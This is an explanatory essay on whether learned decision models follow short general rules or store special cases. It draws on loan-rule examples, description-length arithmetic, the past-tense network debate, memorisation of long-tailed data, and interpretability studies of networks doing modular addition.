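# Do machine-learning decision models follow general rules or accumulate exceptions?

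## What would it mean for a learned model to have a theory?

A decision model is a function, learned by a computer from data, that turns facts about a case into a decision, a score or a prediction. Lenders use such models to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to estimate who is likely to fall ill. A model's builders choose its general shape and its data, but they do not write the rule it ends up applying, so what it has learned is an open question. It may contain something like a theory, meaning a short set of general rules that covers many cases, or a large store of special cases that together produce good answers. The difference matters to anyone who has to explain or justify a single output. It also bears on an older dispute over whether some things should be explained as a historian would explain them or as a natural scientist would.

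### One loan file, handled three ways

A woman applies for a mortgage. She earns $5,000 a month, and her monthly debts, with the new mortgage counted in, would come to $1,700, which is 34% of her income. A written rule can settle her case in one step. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the rulebook of an American company that buys mortgages from lenders, sets the maximum at 36% of stable monthly income for loans that a person assesses by hand. She is under it. Suppose that the lender's file holds her case and three others (the figures are invented):

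| Applicant | Monthly income | Monthly debts | Debts as share of income | Decision on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | $1,700 | 34% | approve |
| B | $4,000 | $1,600 | 40% | refuse |
| C | $6,000 | $2,520 | 42% | approve |
| D | $3,000 | $900 | 30% | approve |

The short rule "approve if debts are at most 36% of income" reproduces three of the four decisions and gets C wrong. Adding "but approve C" to the rule makes it reproduce all four. A bare list of the decisions (A yes, B no, C yes, D yes) is equally accurate on these applicants. But if a fifth applicant has debts at 33% of income, the rule approves him, while the list gives no decision because it has no entry for him.

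C's approval could follow a general rule. The *Selling Guide* allows a ratio of up to 45% if the borrower has a high enough credit score and enough money in reserve. If C meets those conditions, a clause about credit and reserves can replace her name, and it will also cover other borrowers who meet them. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2022) also allows up to 50% for loans that go through the company's automated system and makes exceptions for particular transactions, including cash-out refinancing.

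A general rule is a short statement that gives the right output for many cases, including cases outside the data it was derived from. A local exception is learned behaviour that applies only to a small region of cases and departs from the wider pattern. The difference is one of degree, since a clause that covers one borrower in a thousand comes close to identifying individual borrowers.

### What training produces

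Nobody types in the 36% when a lender trains a model. The model receives features, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as input variables (here income, debts, credit score), together with a label for each past case, the known answer. The simplest kind of model gives each feature one weight and adds the results up:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the features of one applicant. The weights w and the constant b are the parameters, the numbers that training sets. Training runs past cases through the formula and measures the loss, which is how far the predictions fall from the labels. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. A person then picks the threshold above which a score counts as an approval. Neural networks stack many such sums in layers, with a non-linear step between the layers. They have far more parameters, but the same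 procedure sets them.

A written rule has an author and a wording, and the two sides can argue about the wording when an applicant complains. A learned function has only numerical parameters that were adjusted to lower the loss, so if it applies a cutoff at 36%, someone has to analyze the function to find it. One system can use both. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1* describes a statistical assessment that gives points to risk factors, sorts applications by the risk that the borrower will fall behind, and recommends either approval or referral "with caution". A separate set of business rules checks the same application against the *Selling Guide*.

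In the weighted sum above, an extra $100 of debt moves every applicant's score by the same amount. Under the clause about credit and reserves, however, debts at 42% of income can disqualify one applicant but not another. This dependence of one feature's effect on the values of other features is called an interaction. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) orders models by how much interaction they allow. The weighted sum is lowest, followed by models in which each feature may have its own curve, and then by models that add a term for each pair of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a model could use any of these to treat a small group of applicants differently from the rest.

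### Four tests for an explanation

Someone who claims that a loan model has a theory should be able to explain what the theory is. To count as theory-like, the explanation should be short, cover most of what the model does, predict the model's output on kinds of cases that were not used to develop it, and show what would change the outcome. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives reasons for all four criteria, drawing on several schools in the philosophy of science to ask how to choose between two explanations of a neural network.

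Coverage, an explanation's fit to the data at hand, is easily confused with prediction, its fit to data that nobody had when making it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the two and count prediction among the most important virtues of an explanation. They compare it to a held-out exam. The exam can be easy, with more applicants of the familiar sort, or hard, with cases the investigator has sought out because they might contradict the explanation. An explanation of a loan model based on salaried applicants should also be tested on self-employed ones.

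If an explanation must show what would change the outcome, many so-called explanations fail. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations that name the features a system used from explanations that describe how it used them. A chart that ranks "debts" first is the first kind, and it doesn't help B much. From the 36% rule, B can work out that with an income of $4,000, the debts must fall from $1,600 to $1,440.

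None of the tests has a natural pass mark, and doing better on one tends to mean doing worse on another. An account can nearly always cover more cases by growing longer, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Measuring this trade-off requires a unit for the length of an account.

### Counting the bits

Counting rules is too crude, since a rule with one condition and a rule with thirty would both count as one. A better measure is description length, the number of bits (yes-or-no digits) that it takes to write the account down. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explain it through a problem of communication. Two people hold the same table of cases, but one copy lacks the last column, the one with the answers. How few bits can the other person send to fill it in? The facts about each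 applicant cost nothing, because both sides have them already. *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, a 2019 paper on choosing short lists of rules, follows the same convention and charges only for the answers and for the rules themselves. *Seqret* (2025), which looks for rules in sequences of events, states the quantity to minimise as

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the length of the data once the receiver has the model.

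A bare list of 1,000 loan decisions takes 1,000 bits, one for each yes or no. A rule that takes 20 bits to state but gets some decisions wrong can replace the list if each exception is also recorded by its number in the file, which takes about 10 bits. With 50 exceptions, the total is 20 + 500 = 520 bits, about half as many as the list. With 98, it is 20 + 980 = 1,000 bits, so the rule saves nothing, even though it is right in more than 90% of cases.

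The figure of 98 belongs to the code, though, and a better code moves it. Quinlan and Rivest first send the number of exceptions, k, and then send which of the possible sets of k cases is the right one. For n cases that costs

log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k)

bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Putting the loan file through both codes gives these totals, with the 20 bits for the rule included:

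| Exceptions in 1,000 decisions | Each exception named by number | Quinlan and Rivest's code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| 50 | 520 bits | 312 bits |
| 98 | 1,000 bits | 488 bits |
| 200 | 2,020 bits | 747 bits |
| 400 | 4,020 bits | 996 bits |

The break-even point is now at about 407 exceptions. A rule that fails that often is right in fewer than 60% of cases, so the bare list is easy to beat, and an account can beat it while failing badly on coverage. The list is also easy to beat when the answers are lopsided. If a quarter of the applicants are refused, each answer carries less than one bit of information; the entry on entropy in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives 0.81 bits for a one-to-three split. A serious loan rule then has to take fewer than roughly 811 bits, because "approve everybody", with the refusals as exceptions, already gets close to that.

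In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same reasoning to decide whether a pattern exists. He printed six pictures of 900 dots, each with the same black bars under varying amounts of random noise. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. "Black bars, except for the following dots" is much shorter than the list when the noise is light, but in the noisiest picture there are so many exceptions that it is slightly longer. He also ruled out naming the entire picture and sending only the name. A system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names 900 bits long, so this saves nothing, just as a lender cannot shorten the file by calling it "List 7".

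Dennett accepted that for some purposes one can leave out the exceptions and report only the pattern and the rate of noise. For those purposes, "the 36% rule, right nine times in ten" is a fair description of a model, but an applicant can't learn from it whether her case is one of the exceptions.

Counting bits also helps decide when a group of exceptions deserves its own clause. Suppose the clause about credit and reserves takes 30 bits and each exception takes 10. If the clause replaces only the exception for C, the account grows by 20 bits and is worse. If it replaces exceptions for twelve borrowers, the account shrinks by 90 bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a related test, which patches for single cases fail. They call an explanation "hard to vary" when no small edit improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity.

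Quinlan and Rivest prefer a shorter account because it tends to predict better. A decision procedure that fits every known case perfectly may have fitted accidents in the data, and a smaller, imperfect one is often more accurate on new cases. They present this as a reason to expect better predictions, not as a guarantee. They also warn that the result depends on how rules and exceptions are encoded, since an inefficient code for exceptions favours long rules and an inefficient code for rules favours exceptions.

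### Why the form of a model does not settle the matter

The type of model does not settle whether it follows general rules or accumulates exceptions. A decision tree looks like a rulebook because it is a chain of questions that ends in an answer. In an ordinary tree, however, each question concerns one feature, such as "is income above $3,000?". Sheh and Monteath point out that when such a tree has to learn the boundary y = x, it ends up "shattering" this simple idea into many if-then steps. They judge these steps to be as informative to a human reader as the weights of a neural network.

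The loan rule has this boundary. If x is 36% of an applicant's income and y is the applicant's debts, the rule approves the applicant when y is no greater than x. A tree that can test x or y separately, but not compare them, has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase. If applicants are spread evenly over a square, a tree that cuts x into 25 equal bands and sets one limit on y in each band uses 49 tests and still misclassifies 1% of applicants. Halving the errors this way requires twice as many bands. A tree given the ratio of debts to income as a feature needs only one test and makes no errors.

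So a short rule can describe the behaviour of a model with many parts. Sheh and Monteath conclude that the shattered tree does not support a true explanation in terms of these features, which seems right about the tree's own steps. But "it approves when y is at most x, give or take 1%" is a good account of what the tree does, and it passes the four tests even though no line of the tree contains it. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's weights describes the network exactly but explains nothing about its behaviour.

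### The world, the model and the description

An explanation can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts only for one output, or for the outputs on very similar inputs. A global one describes the decision logic over a large part of the input range. Guidotti and colleagues treat these as the ends of a spectrum, and their small example of a model for diagnosing Covid-19 shows that the two can differ even in sign. In the version with a curve for each feature, lung capacity has a positive weight overall but a negative one for the patient they examine. Both explanations are correct, but a patient who heard only the global one would misunderstand her own result.

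The question "Does it follow a rule?" can be about the world, the model, or someone's description of the model. Guidotti and colleagues write f* for the unknown process that ties the facts of a case to its outcome, f for the function that a learning algorithm produces to approximate it, and e for a function simple enough for people to follow. In lending, if the labels record repayment, f* is whatever makes borrowers repay or default. If the labels record loan officers' past decisions, f* is the officers' habits, and a model could capture those perfectly while being wrong about borrowers.

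Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A model might apply a simple rule to borrowers whose behavior follows no simple law, and so predict inaccurately. It might predict defaults well but have no short description. A short description might also match the model's output for every applicant anyone has tried, even though the model reaches its answers another way. Sheh and Monteath stress this last possibility, noting that infinitely many explanations fit any given decision but only one matches the process that produced it. When an explanation comes from observing a model's outputs, they add, there is in general no way to know where it is wrong except to keep testing. A lender may have checked the 36% account on thousands of salaried applicants and still not know what the model does with a retired farmer until someone enters the farmer's figures.

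## Why might training produce many special cases instead of a few rules?

Psychologists and linguists argued about this question in the 1980s, using English verbs. Most verbs follow a rule, adding -ed to form the past tense, but some of the most common are irregular, such as "go" ("went") and "come" ("came"). Children at first know only a few past tenses, mostly irregular, and get them right. Then they start to say "comed" or "camed", and they will add -ed to an invented verb such as "rick". The correct forms return over several years. Many researchers took the middle stage as evidence that children had acquired a rule, since adults do not say "comed" for them to copy.

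### One set of weights for "came" and "looked"

Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) reproduced this sequence with a network that contained no written rule. The network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's root and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with a weight on each of the 211,600 connections between them. Whenever an output unit gave the wrong value, training changed the weights on its connections from active input units by one small step. The first ten rounds used ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. The next 190 rounds added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular.

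The network did well on the ten common verbs until training expanded to include the other 410. For about twenty rounds after that, it produced incorrect past-tense forms like "comed" more strongly than the correct irregular ones. By the end of training, it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs, and it used the same weights to produce both regular and irregular forms.

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 rarer verbs it had not been trained on. For 60 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was among the network's strong responses. It also gave "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling" (alongside "weeped" and "clinged"), so it had learned smaller patterns among the irregular verbs. A few responses were bizarre, such as "squawked" for "squat" and "membled" for "mail". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule can describe what a system does even if the rule isn't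 written anywhere in the system. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, which listed eight failures of the network, including that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, and could not account for how regular forms differ from irregular ones. They also pointed out that failing to see a rule in the wiring proves little, because the circuit diagram of a theorem-proving computer doesn't show any rules either.

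Pinker and his colleagues came to defend an alternative with two parts, a rule and a memory for individual words. According to McClelland and Patterson in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, this account predicts that children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, that the ending should apply to any verb regardless of sound or meaning, and that damage can destroy the rule while sparing the memory. A single network of connections predicts the opposite on each point. The network's error "membled" for "mailed" is awkward for the network account, because a system that works by resemblance depends on which verbs it was trained on, whereas someone who has the rule can say "mailed" without having heard any similar verb.

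Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) gave rules a smaller role. It treats each connection as a soft constraint, which favours one output but can be outweighed by other connections. Hard rules can describe what the system is competent to do, but its actual behaviour will typically deviate from them because the system doesn't use the rules to produce it. Pinker and Prince had objected to calling rules approximate descriptions in this sense. They argued that nobody calls a program an approximate description of what a computer does, since the program and the circuit are both exact descriptions at different levels. On Smolensky's view, the 36% rule could be a good summary of a loan model and still be wrong in some cases that no additional clause would identify.

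Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and wrote that it was "not clear who 'won'", although the network's core ideas had spread through the study of language. Both sides accepted that a speaker has to store "went" somehow, because English contains it. The need to store single cases is less obvious for a model of borrowers or photographs, because an odd case in the data may be only a mistake.

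### Why fitting a single case can pay

Large networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50–80% of new ones right. They therefore fit odd cases as well as common ones, whereas the usual advice is to ignore odd cases. Quinlan and Rivest's preference for shorter accounts rests on the same idea as that advice. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting odd cases can be the best policy available.

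His argument starts from the premise that each class is a mixture of subtypes. Photographs of birds, for example, vary in species, angle and background. A few subtypes are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long-tailed" means. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subtype, and it may be unable to predict the answer for a subtype without a training example of it. Many subtypes will appear exactly once in the dataset.

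A single example like this might come from a subtype that makes up about one case in n, in which case more like it can be expected, or it might be a fluke that will hardly ever recur. One example is not enough to tell which. An algorithm that doesn't fit flukes therefore also misses the rare but real subtypes, which add up to a substantial share of future cases in a long-tailed distribution.

Feldman's formula for the price of leaving one of these examples unfitted is

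τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subtype and E is an average over the frequencies that subtypes might have. In words, τ₁ is how common a subtype should be expected to be, given that it appeared exactly once. Each single example that the model gets wrong adds that much to its expected error on new cases.

A lender's file of 1,000 past decisions shows how this works. Suppose that 70% of applicants belong to common subtypes and the rest are as follows (the figures are invented):

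| | Rare subtypes | Freak subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subtypes | 200 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of all applicants | 20% | 10% |
| Subtypes expected exactly once in the file | 74 | 99 |
| Share of future applicants in those subtypes | 7.4% | 0.1% |

The file should contain about 173 applicants who are the only ones of their subtype, and most of them are outliers. Their subtypes will make up 7.5% of future applicants. A model that fits none of the 173 and guesses yes or no for these subtypes will be wrong half the time, which adds 3.7 percentage points to its error rate. Nearly all the benefit of fitting comes from 74 of the 173, but the model cannot identify those 74, so it does best by fitting them all.

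Errors in the file weaken the argument but don't refute it. If one label in ten is wrong, fitting the 173 still saves about 3 points. But when a wrongly labelled applicant has fifty others of the same subtype in the file, those fifty already show the correct answer, so fitting the mistake can only do harm.

Feldman's illustration uses 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes. The subtypes' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and an algorithm that does not fit the data well has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

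The argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the right decision for a new subtype cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. If the 36% rule already gives the right decision for a lone retired farmer, there is nothing to memorise. The second is that fitting one example also changes the output for similar examples, which Feldman calls coupling. Memorisation helps with new applicants only because coupling makes the memorised example a local exception that also applies to applicants like it.

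### The test on photographs

Memorisation means getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Feldman measures it as the difference between how often a model gets the example right when trained with it and when trained without it, over many training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated this difference for every image in three standard collections. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that were not.

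About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore improved accuracy more than average, even though some were mislabelled or barely recognisable. Memorisation mattered far less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit.

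A more specific prediction is that a memorised image should help a model classify particular new images of the same subtype. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs cut overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

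This is close to what the theory predicts. However, the strongest pairs, those above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, which reflects how people assembled the collections and is little evidence about rare subtypes. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of these were similar-looking pictures from different sources. Feldman and Zhang also concluded that, in decisions about people, a technique that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data.

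*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by proposing that memorised rare examples can help with new combinations of rare features, as well as with near copies of themselves. If so, some exceptions are more reusable than Feldman's model allows. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that heavy label noise can make memorisation harmful, and that nobody has established how far the theoretical results carry over from their special settings to typical datasets.

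### Dense data without a rule

Feldman's argument concerns rare cases. For common ones, a model might do without a rule because it has seen so many examples that every new case lies between old ones. The neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein make this argument in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). A model with very many parameters and densely sampled data can interpolate, or fill in the gaps between known points, accurately without finding the rule that generated them.

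Squaring numbers is a simple example. Suppose a table lists the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, and straight lines join neighbouring entries. Between 0 and 10 the result is never wrong by more than 0.0025, and halving the gaps makes the largest error four times smaller. But the table doesn't contain the rule "multiply the number by itself", and extending the last line to 20 gives 299 instead of 400. With entries ten times closer together, it gives 299.9. More data from the same range barely improves the table's answers outside that range, even when it makes those inside almost perfect.

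*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* argues from simulations that a visual system could develop by adjusting large numbers of parameters to the stream of images it receives, without learning any simple rules or simple representations. With enough data, the representations it learned would still track the objects that produced the images.

Dense sampling is difficult when there are many features. If a lender records twenty facts about each applicant and divides each into ten bands, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, and any file covers only a tiny fraction of them. Direct fit can work only if real applicants are concentrated in a small part of that space. Cases in the long tail are sparse by definition, so the thesis explains good performance on familiar cases better than on rare ones. It also needs to explain why models fill the gaps sensibly.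 Straight lines between the training examples are a reasonable guess, but infinitely many erratic curves pass through the same points.

### The case for simplicity

A small example shows how much that last problem matters. Suppose a lender knows seven yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible applicants, and the file gives the correct decision for 100 of them. The other 28 can be decided in 2²⁸ ways, so about 268 million different functions fit the file perfectly. For any given applicant outside the file, exactly half of these functions return "approve". A method that picked one of them at random would therefore do no better than a coin toss on new cases. Trained networks do much better than that, so they must have an inductive bias, a tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another.

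*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2023) argues that neural networks are biased toward simple functions, those with short descriptions. Many settings of a network's weights produce the same simple function, while very few produce any particular complicated one, so a search through the weights is far more likely to find a simple function. Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but the paper argues that the bias is strong enough to make up for this.

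If they are right, a network trained on data with a short rule behind it will tend to find a short rule instead of storing a huge number of special cases. This can be true even of a large network, because a network with many parts can still have a short description, like the tree with 49 tests. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

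Data can override the bias toward simplicity. Feldman cites an experiment in which researchers gave random labels to the images in ImageNet, so that no rule connected picture and label. A standard network got 91% of the training images right and 99.9% of new ones wrong. He also notes that a preference for simplicity can explain which function a network learns among those that fit the data, but not why it fits nearly all the data, mislabelled images included, when a simpler function would fit less of it.

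### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a model that falls somewhere between a few general rules and a list of special cases. They suppose that a network learns discrete chunks of knowledge, which they call quanta, starting with the most frequently used. The model is meant to explain scaling laws, the regular decrease in a network's loss as the network gets bigger or is trained on more data.

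Suppose the skills are numbered from most to least used, and skill k has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is now a constant that sets how steeply use falls off. The loss that remains after the first n skills is then proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 1, the first ten skills cover about 94% of all uses, and the next ten add less than 3 points. Skill 20 is a quarter as common as skill 10, so the training data must contain four times as many examples for it to appear equally often. Doubling the number of skills therefore takes four times the data but only halves the remaining loss.

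Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets. They then sorted a language model's behaviour into skills automatically and found, tentatively, that the frequencies roughly followed the law that the scaling of language models would require. Others have since adjusted the picture:

- *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar spread of subtasks from a model of how data clusters, but it suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.
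- *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls over the course of training.
- *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the same assumptions for the case where data is scarce. Going over the same text again adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much distinct data there is.

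This counts against the view that networks mostly store individual examples, since a network uses each skill repeatedly. It gives less support to the idea that networks learn a short theory. A network that learned its skills this way would have a few very general ones and thousands of increasingly narrow ones, with no natural boundary between rules and exceptions.

### A rule and its exception in the same weights

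A preference for simplicity is compatible with a long tail of exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network small enough to check by hand, with eight input units and eight output units. Each input turns on one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so (2, 5, 8) gives (2, 5, 7). Of the 18 possible inputs, 17 follow the rule. The exception is (1, 4, 7), which stays unchanged.

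Output unit 7 must therefore come on whenever input 8 is on, and also for (1, 4, 7). These weights, chosen here for easy arithmetic, do the job if the unit comes on when the sum is above zero:

| Input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to output 7 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −3 | +5 |

For (1, 4, 7) the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = +1, so the unit comes on, as the exception requires. For its neighbour (1, 5, 7) the sum is −3, so the unit stays off. For (2, 5, 8), a regular case, the sum is +1. The rule alone would need only the last two weights, and the sum for (2, 5, 8) would then be +5. The exception depends on the other six weights, which also affect the sum in every regular case and leave some of those cases with less room for error.

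Rumelhart and McClelland first gave their network one regular pair and the exception, and it learned both as unrelated facts. When they then presented all 18 pairs, it picked up the rule within ten rounds and began to get the exception wrong. It still failed on the exception more than half the time after 40 rounds, but was right on nearly everything after 500. The network relearned the exception only once it had few other errors left to correct.

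Counting bits gives the same answer for the lender's file. Suppose a 20-bit rule is wrong on half of the 173 applicants who are the only ones in their subtype and right on everyone else. In Quinlan and Rivest's code, the rule and its 86 or so exceptions take about 450 bits, against 1,000 for the bare list. So a system that has to reproduce the whole file ends up with a rule plus exceptions, even if it strongly prefers short descriptions. The rule gets 91% of the decisions right but takes up less than a twentieth of the description. The model therefore mostly follows a rule, even though most of its description is exceptions.

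A large network is unlikely to store those exceptions in one place. To measure memorisation with less computation, Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the CIFAR-100 images, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. This method counted 38 training images as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained entire networks. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers, where the network had learned to represent the unusual images as similar to ordinary members of their class.

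## What do researchers find inside networks that do arithmetic?

Addition has a well-known rule that covers every case, so researchers can examine a network that adds and check whether it computes the rule, stores the answers, or does something in between. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's procedure from its weights and internal signals. The same check is harder for a task like telling birds apart in photographs, because nobody has a complete rule for it. When a network stores odd pictures, it is hard to say whether it failed to learn a rule or there was none to find.

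### Adding on a clock face

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

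The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer layer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the input to another, followed by a bank of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from a weighted sum of its inputs. The network then scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score.

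Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. P is the modulus, and k, the frequency, is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry then add the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

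Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. Nine is at 270°, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. Five is at 150°, where the cosine is −0.866 and the sine is 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of their sum, 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives the sine, (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or two o'clock.

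One frequency leaves the wrong answers 1 and 3 close behind, at 0.87. Adding a second frequency, here k = 5, pushes them down:

| Candidate answer | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 11 | 6 or 10 | 7 or 9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with k = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

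The network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five from the output, the loss rose sharply. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the network's output had been making its performance slightly worse.

This is about as close to a theory as a trained network has come. A list of the 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the formula and its five frequencies fit on one line. The formula also covers the 70% of pairs that the network never trained on. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes, then gradually formed the circular procedure until about pass 9,400. Its accuracy on new pairs did not visibly improve until the memorised material disappeared, when it jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a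 penalty on large weights, because the rule needs less weight than the memorised answers. Without that penalty or a similar one, their networks never grokked.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock and asked whether networks always learn it. They trained networks to add modulo 59. One with the standard design learned the Clock, but one whose attention could not adjust to the input learned a different procedure, which they called the Pizza.

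The Pizza algorithm starts from the same angles but takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°, the average of 270° and 150°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in.

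This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 2 and 8. In the formula for the scores, the weakness appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For 9 and 5 the factor is 0.5, and for 4 and 10 it is 0. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network handles pairs like 4 and 10 by using several circles with different frequencies. One circle alone got 32.8% of the sums right, and three got 91.4%. Other networks learned procedures that were neither Clock nor Pizza, so even a task with one short rule seems to allow several quite different solutions.

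In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the solutions are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem into smaller ones. For example, 9 plus 5 modulo 12 can be found from the sum's remainders on division by 3 and by 4, which are both 2. The first remainder leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possible answers, and the second leaves 2, 6 and 10, so the answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

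The number 59 is prime, so it cannot be split this way, but a wave can produce nearly the same result. In addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, and the response falls from 1 at 0 to 0.996 at 6 and 0.89 at 30. Each neuron picks out an approximate family of numbers, and the correct answer is the number these families share.

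McCracken and colleagues also prove that few frequencies are needed. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies modulo 113, or nine for a modulus a hundred times larger, give a 90% probability that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score. In networks of one to four layers, they could usually replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

They compare their procedure to a search method that stays the same whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise proposes that the networks compute the same map, from two angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. But predicting errors still requires the more detailed description because, as Zhong and colleagues found, a single Pizza circle fails on opposite numbers and a single Clock circle does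 not.

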